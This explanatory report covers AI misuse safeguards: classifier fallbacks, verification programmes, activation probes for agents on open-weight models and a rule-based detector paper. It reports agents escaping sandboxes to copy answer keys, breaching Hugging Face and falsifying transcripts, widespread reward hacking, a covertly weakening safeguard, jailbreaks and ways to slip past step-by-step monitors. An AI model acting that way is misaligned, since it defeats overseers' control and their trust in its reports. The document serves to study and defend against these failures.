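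To train the cyber system, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added variations that imitated jailbreaks, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks the model performs as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. For a public contest on Opus 4.8, Anthropic could reuse the language-model classifier but had to train a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations.

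In ExploitBench, one test of such tasks, a model has to turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Each attempt could run to 300 turns, so the flag generally came early, though the stronger model had already been working for some time. The test contains no harmless sessions, so it can't measure the false positive rate.

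It also included no one who was trying to evade detection. Britain's AI Security Institute did try, and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

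### What a fallback takes away

Under fallback, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, so how mild the intervention is depends on the gap in capability between them. Anthropic's system card gives results for Opus 4.8 and for Mythos 5, whose results show what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known vulnerability from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
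| Crashing open-source software without hints (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Share of the steps towards a full attack completed (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Building a complete working attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The weaker model is nearly as good as the stronger one at reproducing known flaws, but much worse at building attacks with them. A defender who needs to confirm a reported bug therefore loses little from the switch, while someone who wants to use the bug in an attack loses most of the help. A refusal would help neither of them, and Anthropic argues that a response from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience for the user.

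But professional testers also build attacks, to show that a weakness is real, and the fallback removes the ability they wanted to pay for. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, has its own safeguards, so it may refuse as well.

According to Anthropic, a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back, and the old request may then trigger another fallback because it is still part of the conversation. For example, someone who asks about a computer virus and then about a tax return may get the tax help from Opus 4.8. One user complained in a reply to Anthropic's announcement about having to stop the answer, change the model back and try again. Users probably lose the most on long tasks, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with task length and complexity.

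The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. This is a sensible defence, since an attacker could otherwise hide a request in a file. But it also means a user can lose access to the stronger model because of text somebody else wrote. For example, an agent may trigger a fallback by reading a web page about a recent hack, and the user may not know which passage was responsible.

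### A wide safety margin

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. On Sonnet 4.5, the weapons cascade had flagged 0.05% of queries. These figures aren't directly comparable because sessions contain several queries, but if each session had 20 queries and flags were independent, the Sonnet 4.5 rate would mean flags in only about 1% of sessions. Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects, and Anthropic deliberately made them cautious.

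If harmful use is rare, most of these flags must have been false alarms. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and 5% of sessions were flagged, at most 2% of flags would be correct. Fallback would then do more good than harm only if a correct flag prevented more than 49 times as much harm as a mistaken one caused. Anthropic's case for caution is roughly that a successful cyberattack or biological weapon could be catastrophic, whereas most people who get an answer from Opus 4.8 lose little.

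In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls the harmless requests it deliberately blocks a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wide margin reduces the number of missed harmful requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that makes a request look only slightly less dangerous may unlock something in the margin without unlocking anything seriously harmful.

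Anthropic later published the rules for its cyber classifiers, which divide uses into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and developing exploits. It allows much low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. Benign uses, including debugging and secure coding, should go through.

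These categories are difficult for any probe to learn because, as with requests to Gemini, the conversation may not show who is asking or what they are authorised to do. The rules also treat finding a vulnerability as high-risk only if other widely available models could not find it. A competitor's release of a better model could therefore change a request's category without changing its text or Claude's activations.

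Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. When the US government learned of this, three days after the launch, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

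Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which the company classes as benign under its own rules. Anthropic accepted these extra false alarms to stop one technique.

Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It cites this as evidence that the jailbreak was minor. A security researcher could also use it to argue against blocking such requests, since an attacker can use another model while Fable 5's customers put up with the false alarms. Anthropic responds that the margin is meant to keep attackers from the more dangerous abilities beyond it. That is reasonable if the margin makes those abilities harder to reach, but the published tests don't compare jailbreaks under wide and narrow margins.

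Some people who welcomed the model also thought the classifiers were too sensitive. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Another user complained that Fable 5 had suggested a security review that then triggered the classifiers.

### Biology, blocked on purpose and then partly allowed

At launch, Anthropic sent almost all biology requests to Opus 4.8 instead of trying to separate harmful ones from harmless ones. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer confident that this was enough.

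Mythos 5's test results help explain why. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three with a specialist. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show how large the effect is, but the result suggests that the model can partly replace scarce expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

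The other part of the argument is that skilled attackers can disguise their purpose. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A state weapons programme could present its work as research of this kind. A classifier for harmful intent might miss it, but a classifier for biology would not, because the subject is much harder to disguise than the purpose.

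The same examples support the objection, because if good medical research often resembles dangerous work, blocking everything that looks dangerous also blocks much of that research. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the restrictions by imagining a model that apologises for being unable to help with cancer. He argued that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress and does more harm than good. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions sometimes comically broad, but still thought Fable 5 was clearly the best model available.

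Anthropic never denied that broad blocking had drawbacks, but chose it because it estimated that the alternative would delay the whole model by weeks or months. This made sense for programmers and lawyers, who got Fable 5 sooner. It was of little use to biologists, though, because it fell back to another model on nearly every professional question they asked. The average fallback rate of 5% of sessions doesn't show this, because the fallbacks were concentrated in one group.

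On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described permitted uses in more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and explain biology to students. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

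The 85% reduction covers all fallbacks, including correct ones, so false alarms may have fallen by a different amount. Suppose Anthropic still wanted 10 of every 100 original fallbacks. If the new classifier kept all 10 and only five others, false alarms would have fallen from 90 to five, or by 94%. If it kept only five of the 10, along with 10 others, the total would still be 15, but the classifier would miss half of the requests it was meant to catch.

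Simply raising the threshold could have produced 85% fewer flags, but so could better rules and training data, which can reduce false alarms without adding misses. Anthropic's account suggests that much of the improvement came from better rules and training data, because questions about symptoms are easy to tell apart from questions about designing viruses once the rules require it. Outsiders would need the miss rates before and after the update to confirm this, and Anthropic doesn't report them. It says only that it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

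### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic wrote in the original *System Card* that one of Fable 5's safeguards, unlike its other interventions, would not be visible to the user. It applied to people building frontier language models, for example those working on the software that trains a model across thousands of chips. The model would still respond to them, but with its effectiveness deliberately limited (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

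The company's reason was that other developers might use Claude to build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company thought technical enforcement would stop those most willing to ignore the terms.

Criticism came within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the practice "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that safety claims serve to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. He proposed that the leading laboratory should instead stop using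 its best model this way and let others do so, Fortune (2026) reported.

Within two days, Anthropic reversed course and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that users can test a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard, it said, can target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false alarms.

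Suppose someone wants help with a forbidden task and rewords the request 50 times. If a notice appears after each failed attempt, they know when they have succeeded. To make the search harder, the developer has to block many similar wordings, including harmless ones. If no notice appears, the person can't easily tell a weakened answer from a full one, so the developer can use a narrower rule. In the longer version of the statement, which frb1 shared as *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would therefore cause more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

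However, secrecy makes each false alarm worse. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work, or publish an incorrect comparison of models. They also can't appeal, because they don't know anything has happened, so Anthropic would not hear about its mistakes from the people best placed to notice them. This made the company's claim of very few false alarms especially hard for anyone else to check. Two users who replied to the statement said that hidden switches had made it impossible to compare models fairly, and that they could now see which model had answered.

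Visibility may have caused fewer problems than Anthropic feared. By September, the company listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, though it gave no figures. Willison had hoped Anthropic would drop this category of refusals altogether, but it later added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5, with a visible fallback to Opus 5.

### Complaints, bills and trust

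Users who think a flag was wrong can report it with a command in Claude Code or a thumbs-down in the apps, and API customers can submit an appeal form. Anthropic says it uses these reports to narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise ordinary users a ruling on their particular request, and a report doesn't affect the conversation in progress. Organisations with verified access have a separate form. Fintable (2026) published an email in which Anthropic promised one such organisation that it would review the specific block. Anthropic publishes numbers for appeals against account bans but none for fallbacks.

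As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a request that it blocks before any output if the reason is biology, distillation or building frontier models, but not if the reason is cybersecurity. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the text already written. The user also pays for the fallback answer at the second model's price, minus a credit because that model has to process the conversation again.

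Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it limits the charge to the categories with the fewest false alarms. This implies that its cyber classifiers were still making more mistakes than its biology classifiers. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly blocked request with 100,000 tokens of documents would cost a dollar. An attacker who tried 10,000 variations of a 1,000-token prompt would pay $100. The fee may discourage very large campaigns, such as distillation, but would do little to deter a well-funded group looking for a jailbreak.

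Anthropic also says it is adjusting its classifiers to factor in "a range of account trust signals". This makes statistical sense because the base rate of misuse differs between groups of accounts. But Anthropic doesn't name the signals on its help page. A user who shares an innocent feature with abusive accounts might get more fallbacks than a colleague who asks the same questions, with no obvious way to find out why.

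### Verified access

Since the classifiers often can't distinguish defenders from attackers, Anthropic lets some users prove who they are. In July 2026, its Cyber Verification Program had one level of access, which lifted blocks on dual-use work but not on prohibited uses. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. It then announced a wider programme in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new version, which dates from 6 October and has three tiers.

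| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

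All three tiers include Mythos models, so an approved tester can now use the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers block. Individuals have to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations need a registration number and security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic reviews each application for the Specialized tier with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other uses remain forbidden in every tier.

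The programme also requires Anthropic to retain participants' data, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models, including ordinary use of Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests and partly to identify false alarms. The company says it logs all human access to this data and doesn't train new models on it.

Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards for internal research. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic is withholding its best models from science, but students and researchers without an eligible institution are still subject to the general classifiers.

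The access rules for security work suit established companies best. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential can qualify for Red Team access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for Defense access, which covers checking whether a vulnerability is real. Developing exploits requires Red Team access, which individuals cannot get whatever their record.

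## Monitoring agents on open-weight models

Anthropic can decide who gets Mythos 5 because every request passes through systems it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in the summer of 2026. In October, two American companies launched monitors for agents that run on it: Goodfire, which studies how neural networks work internally, and Baseten, which hosts models for other businesses. An agent is a model that works through a long task largely on its own, running commands, reading files and using the results to choose its next step.

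### Scoring a whole session

Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes a session that would be hard to judge one step at a time. The research firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3 in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the sandbox blocked only incoming traffic. Kimi K3 discovered this while inspecting its environment, used standard command-line tools to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, and answered the test with the reference solutions it found there. Programming agents routinely inspect their environment and fetch files from GitHub. These steps were wrong only because the internet was off limits and the files were the answers, and a monitor that looks at a single command may have neither piece of information.

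The simplest way to score a session is to take its highest step score. But false alarms build up over repeated checks. To flag no more than 5.5% of harmless sessions with 200 independent steps each, a probe could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 3,500. Real steps aren't independent because they belong to the same task. A cyber probe may raise repeated false alarms on an agent repairing a login system and none on one tidying a spreadsheet. This clustering means that fewer sessions are flagged than the calculation suggests, but also that a user whose harmless task sets off the probe can't solve the problem by starting again.

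Another approach is to add up evidence over the session. A standard rule from industrial quality control keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − c),

where z_t is the score of step t and c is an allowance subtracted each time. Suppose c is 1, ordinary steps score 0, mildly suspicious steps score 2, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. One odd step that scores 4 raises the total to 3, and three ordinary steps bring it back to zero. Five mildly suspicious steps in a row set off the alarm, although none of them would have stood out by itself. The drawback is that the first four have already happened by then. An agent that alternated suspicious steps with ordinary ones would never set it off at all.

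The delay matters because some steps can't be undone. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A catch rate for whole sessions counts an alarm at step 3 or step 30 of such an attack as a success, even though the earlier alarm could prevent nearly all of the damage and the later one hardly any.

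Agents offer a convenient place to intervene because the model only writes a command and separate software carries it out. That software can hold the command until a check is complete. *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's monitor Watcher passes suspicious actions to a stronger model and then asks a person to approve or reject them. Holding every command would make an agent very slow, so it would be more practical to hold only those that delete data, send messages or spend money. A false alarm would then cause a delay of a few minutes instead of the loss of hours of work.

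### What Goodfire and Baseten offer

The new monitors use a cascade, like those at Google and Anthropic. Probes score each step the agent takes, and a second model reviews the sessions the probes flag. The customer, usually a business building a product on the model, chooses how to respond to a flag, from logging it to refusing the request.

The vendor's figures, which cover only Kimi K3, show that the monitors catch 93% of malicious hacking sessions, flag 5.5% of harmless ones for review, and cost about $185 per million exchanges. In 100,000 harmless sessions, they would raise 5,500 false alarms. These do little harm if the customer only logs them. If a person spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take over 900 hours, about half a year of one employee's time. If the customer refuses every flagged session without waiting for the review, 5,500 users lose their work.

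The second model should clear many of these sessions, so the share wrongly refused after review could be far below 5.5%, but the headline figures don't include its error rate on flagged sessions. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, about 1.7% of the probes' flags would be correct. A second model that cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept every correct flag would raise this to about 14%. That is still too low for automatic refusals unless an attack would do much more harm than wrongly stopping a session.

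Another early report of the launch gives different figures:

| | Main figures | Other early report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions caught | 93% | 94% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| Cost | $185 per million exchanges | $51 for 1,500 sessions |
| False alarms in 100,000 harmless sessions | 5,500 | 8,700 |
| Correct flags if 1 session in 1,000 is malicious | 1.7% | 1.1% |

It is unclear whether these figures come from different tests, whether one set corrects the other, or whether both describe the same monitor at two thresholds. If scores for harmless and malicious sessions followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor that caught 93% of malicious sessions at a false positive rate of 5.5% would catch about 96% at 8.7%, which is close to the reported 94%. The prices may also agree. The second works out to 3.4 cents per session, and the first matches it if a session contains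 about 184 exchanges, which is plausible for an agent.

The choice between the two pairs of rates would matter to a customer, though. With 100 malicious sessions among 100,000 harmless ones, moving from the first pair to the second would catch one more attack but create 3,200 more false alarms.

Either price is low compared with reading everything afterwards. When the evaluation organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, described below, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team spent roughly $400,000 on using AI models to help read them. The costs aren't directly comparable, because an investigation has to explain what happened in detail and a monitor doesn't, but no company could afford to examine all its traffic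 that closely.

### When most sessions deserve a flag

A few weeks before the launch, Goodfire's researchers had tested probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task's designer wanted, for example by finding the answer key. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues report finding it in 50% to 96% of runs by Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models on three common tests for agents.

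The researchers located a direction associated with cheating by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. To check what it represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. These included a passage about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and one about a program that hid information it would need later. The team then built probes that, it says, catch cases missed by language models reading the agent's written reasoning, and that also work well on data unlike their training examples. (Whether such a signal shows that a model intends to cheat is a harder question.)

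At these rates, precision is hardly a problem. If a probe caught 90% of reward hacking and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, about 95% of its flags would be correct even if only half the runs contained reward hacking. But a developer who stopped every flagged run would have few runs left. Goodfire suggests pausing runs to stop a hack in progress. It also suggests using the flags to find faulty environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can repair them before further training. The second use seems better suited to a behaviour this common.

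The definition is also broad, covering reciting a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests as well as more serious conduct. A reward-hacking flag on a customer's coding agent might therefore justify checking the code before using it, but it would be weak evidence of a security breach.

### Who has to run the monitor

Moonshot can't monitor Kimi K3 on other people's computers. Whoever operates those machines has to run the probe or let someone else run it. Baseten, for example, offers Kimi K3 through a shared interface and on servers dedicated to a single customer.

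Kimi K3 needs outside monitoring more than most models because its safeguards are weak. The Decoder reports that the government institutes found it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. They judged it capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks when someone directs it and gives it initial access, though well behind the leading American models.

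Hosting companies are a reasonable place to put a monitor because few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Most users will therefore rent access, and a host can add a probe without changing the model, though this takes specialised engineering. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. It points out that models in real use are harder to study than small research models because they have more complex architectures, reason over many steps and call outside tools.

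However, a serious attacker can rent bare servers and load the weights without the probes, or use a host that has none. If 30% of malicious sessions ran on monitored hosts, a monitor with a 93% catch rate would catch about 28% of all malicious sessions, and that figure would fall as attackers learned which hosts to avoid. Semafor's *View* argues that trying to enforce a ban on open models would be futile and that it's better to prepare for people using powerful models without guardrails. On that view, monitoring by hosts is useful against careless or opportunistic misuse, but potential victims still have to defend themselves against other attacks.

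Letting the customer choose the response leaves another gap. A company that offers a coding assistant has good reason to catch users who use it to harm others, and to find out when its own agent has left the sandbox. But a customer who is the attacker would choose logging and ignore the log. A host could prevent this by setting a minimum response for the most serious flags, such as a review by its own staff. It would then have to take responsibility for false alarms and explain to customers why it was reading their sessions.

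Customers can also retrain an open-weight model, which can make a probe's threshold unreliable, as it did with the updated models that Shire and Kim tested. The published rates for Kimi K3 may therefore not hold for a customer's modified copy, and the customer may not know that they need to be measured again.

People who can't access a model's activations can instead run a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and apply probes to that, as *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) proposes. The probes could show that a request concerns hacking, but they would be a much poorer guide to what the larger model was about to do, because the smaller model has its own activations and might not have made the same plan.

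### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during an internal test of cyber skills. They had been cut off from the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), they coordinated on an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that they reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's database.

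OpenAI already had monitors for this kind of behaviour but hadn't switched them on for these tests. As Henry recounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that if the company's current monitor of written reasoning had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they reached external services.

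That is credible, since 30 hours is a long time to find someone who can shut down a test. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also expanded the system because of this incident, so the incident is an easier test than a new one would be. Replaying one incident also can't show how many false alarms staff would have received that week, and people who get too many tend to respond slowly.

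A case from September is better evidence because the monitors were running at the time. In July, nobody had connected a detector to the tests, so even an excellent one would not have helped. In the September case, a model used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet during a training run that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened the isolation.

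Neither case is evidence that probes work on agents. The monitor in OpenAI's August claim reads what the model writes, and Henry searched OpenAI's report and METR's 91-page investigation without finding the word "activation". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the present system, followed by a model that reviews the conversation, an investigating agent, and people. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass the probes and go directly to the reviewing model. If the system already worked this way in September, a probe probably played no part in that detection.

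The July incident gives a reason to use probes. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. An agent can't edit its activations afterwards in the same way, so a probe that scored them as the model ran would have produced a record the agents couldn't rewrite. We don't know whether the probe would have detected what they were doing.

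OpenAI is still testing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Where it uses them, it accepts more false alarms to miss fewer cases, and it sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the reviewing model. If the probes missed 200 serious cases in a month, this sample would contain about ten. That would be enough to warn OpenAI that the probes were failing, provided the reviewing model recognised the cases, but the other 190 or so would go unreviewed.

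## Rules that combine several detected concepts

A probe trained on a whole category, such as cyber misuse, returns a single score, so a reviewer can't tell from a high score what in the conversation caused it. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) divide such categories into smaller parts in *GAVEL* (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic). Their system detects simple things such as making a threat, discussing tax or telling someone to click a link, and logical rules define which combinations raise an alarm. For example, threats and tax questions can each appear in harmless contexts, such as a crime novel or an accountant's work, but a chatbot that threatens people over their taxes is probably running a scam.

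The team presented the work at ICLR. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports that the team also presented it at the security conference Black Hat USA, and describes the work as still a research project.

### Choosing and detecting the elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues call the parts "cognitive elements" and use 23 of them. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click, download or send something. Three are tasks (creating content, building trust and writing database queries), six are kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation or payment tools.

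The team chooses elements by starting with one specific misuse, such as automating a financial phone scam, and listing the few activities and topics it involves. Elements that are too narrow make the rules very long, while elements that are too broad cause the same false alarms as a category probe.

GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short examples of each element. Feeding these to the monitored model unchanged produced weak signals, so the team asked the model to revise each example while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. The activations come from the attention step, in which a layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Detectors trained on these activations caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for detectors trained on activations from another part of the same layers.

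A single small neural network reads the activations in five-token segments and gives a separate probability for each element. Each training example has only one label, even if it contains several elements. For instance, one of the paper's sample threats tells the reader to pay or regret it. During training, this counts as an example of a threat and as a counterexample for telling someone to send money, which could teach the network to miss instructions to send money when they come with a threat.

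### Writing a rule and changing it

The paper's rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or opening malicious links, reads:

`refuse if task:creating_content AND (directive:click OR directive:grant OR directive:personal_information)`

The elements don't have to appear at the same token. The program records which ones have passed their thresholds within a window of text and checks the rule against that record. In most of the experiments, the window is the whole conversation. This helps detect a romance scam, where the model may build trust for a long time before it mentions money. But it can also combine unrelated elements. If a user asks for help with a newsletter and later with a printer, and the model says to click "Install", the phishing rule fires.

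Long windows also give every detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose three detectors each wrongly fire on one segment in 10,000, independently of one another. In a conversation of 500 tokens, or 100 segments, each detector has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chance that all three fire is about one in a million. In a conversation of 25,000 tokens, those chances rise to about 39% and 6%.

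An operator who gets too many alarms about newsletters can change an OR to an AND in the rule without retraining anything. If a rule needs a new element, as one about impersonating a bank might, the operator has to produce examples, collect activations and retrain the network. Even a small edit to a rule changes the error rates, so the operator has to measure them again.

Rules can also contain NOT, although none of the nine in the paper does. For example, an operator might use it to exempt security training from the phishing rule. A false alarm from the training detector would then make the rule miss real phishing, and an attacker could cause that false alarm deliberately by describing the scam as a training exercise.

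### What AND and OR do to the errors

Consider a simpler phishing rule that requires three elements: creating content, telling someone to click, and personal information. Suppose each detector has a false positive rate of 5% per conversation and catches its element 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the rule's false positive rate is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01%,

and its detection rate is

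0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

With OR, a false alarm from any one of the three detectors triggers the rule, but the rule misses an attack only if all three miss it. The false positive rate becomes 1 − 0.95³, about 14%, and the detection rate becomes 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. The last column of the table assumes that one conversation in 10,000 is phishing.

| Rule | False positive rate | Phishing caught | Precision |
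|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Content AND click AND personal information | 0.01% | 73% | 37% |
| Content AND (click OR personal information) | 0.5% | 89% | 1.8% |
| Content OR click OR personal information | 14% | 99.9% | 0.07% |

Real detectors are unlikely to make independent errors, since they all use the same activations from the same network. Suppose the first detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, the second also flags half of those, and the third flags half of the conversations that the first two both flag. The rule that requires all three then has a false positive rate of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%, a hundred times the rate if their errors were independent, and its precision falls from 37% to about 0.6%. If the detectors always erred together, the false positive rate would be 5%, the same as for one detector.

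Correlated misses have the opposite effect on this rule. If all three detectors miss the same attacks, the rule catches 90% of attacks instead of 73%, because no detector adds misses of its own. For the rule that joins all three with OR, complete correlation reduces false alarms from 14% to 5% but also reduces detection from 99.9% to 90%.

The calculation also assumes that every phishing attempt contains all three elements and that harmless conversations contain none. Even with perfect detectors, the strict rule would miss a text message that has a malicious link but never mentions personal information, and it would flag an honest newsletter that asks readers to click a link and enter their names.

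### How the nine rules performed

The team tested nine rules, mainly on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. For each kind of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. The team set aside 50 of each 150 harmful conversations for choosing thresholds. The rates below come from a comparison with GPT-4.

| Misuse | Rule | Caught | Harmless flagged |
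|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide something OR personal information) | 95% | 0% |
| Attacks on databases | Write a query AND incorrect query syntax | 89% | 0% |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiracy AND (emotional engagement OR posing as human OR flattery) | 90% | 1% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threat OR hate speech) | 100% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics | 99% | 1% |
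| Racist content | Create content AND ethnicity AND (threat OR hate speech) | 99% | 2% |
| Tax scam | Threat AND taxation | 86% | 0% |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement AND (any instruction OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR posing as human) | 100% | 1% |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction | 90% | 4% |

The romance rule has three conditions and still caught every scam. One likely reason is that the test conversations ran for 7 to 18 exchanges, so each detector had many chances to fire. Misses would compound more in short messages.

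Some of the false positive rates are less certain than they look. The rate for shopping scams is 4% here, but it rounds to 0% in the paper's main comparison and is 14% in a test of which activations to use. Even with no false alarms in 500 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

The main comparison averages results over all nine kinds of misuse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones let through, so random guessing scores 50%.

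| Method | How it works | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Rules over elements | 96% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model that reads text | 93% | 3% |
| Category classifier | Same kind of activations, one label per misuse | 92% | 7% |
| RepBending | Model retrained to refuse | 87% | 2% |
| Circuit Breakers | Model retrained to refuse | 69% | 6% |
| OpenAI Moderator | Commercial text classifier | 69% | under 1% |
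| JBShield | Concept vectors | 63% | 1% |
| CAST | Concept vectors | 59% | 60% |
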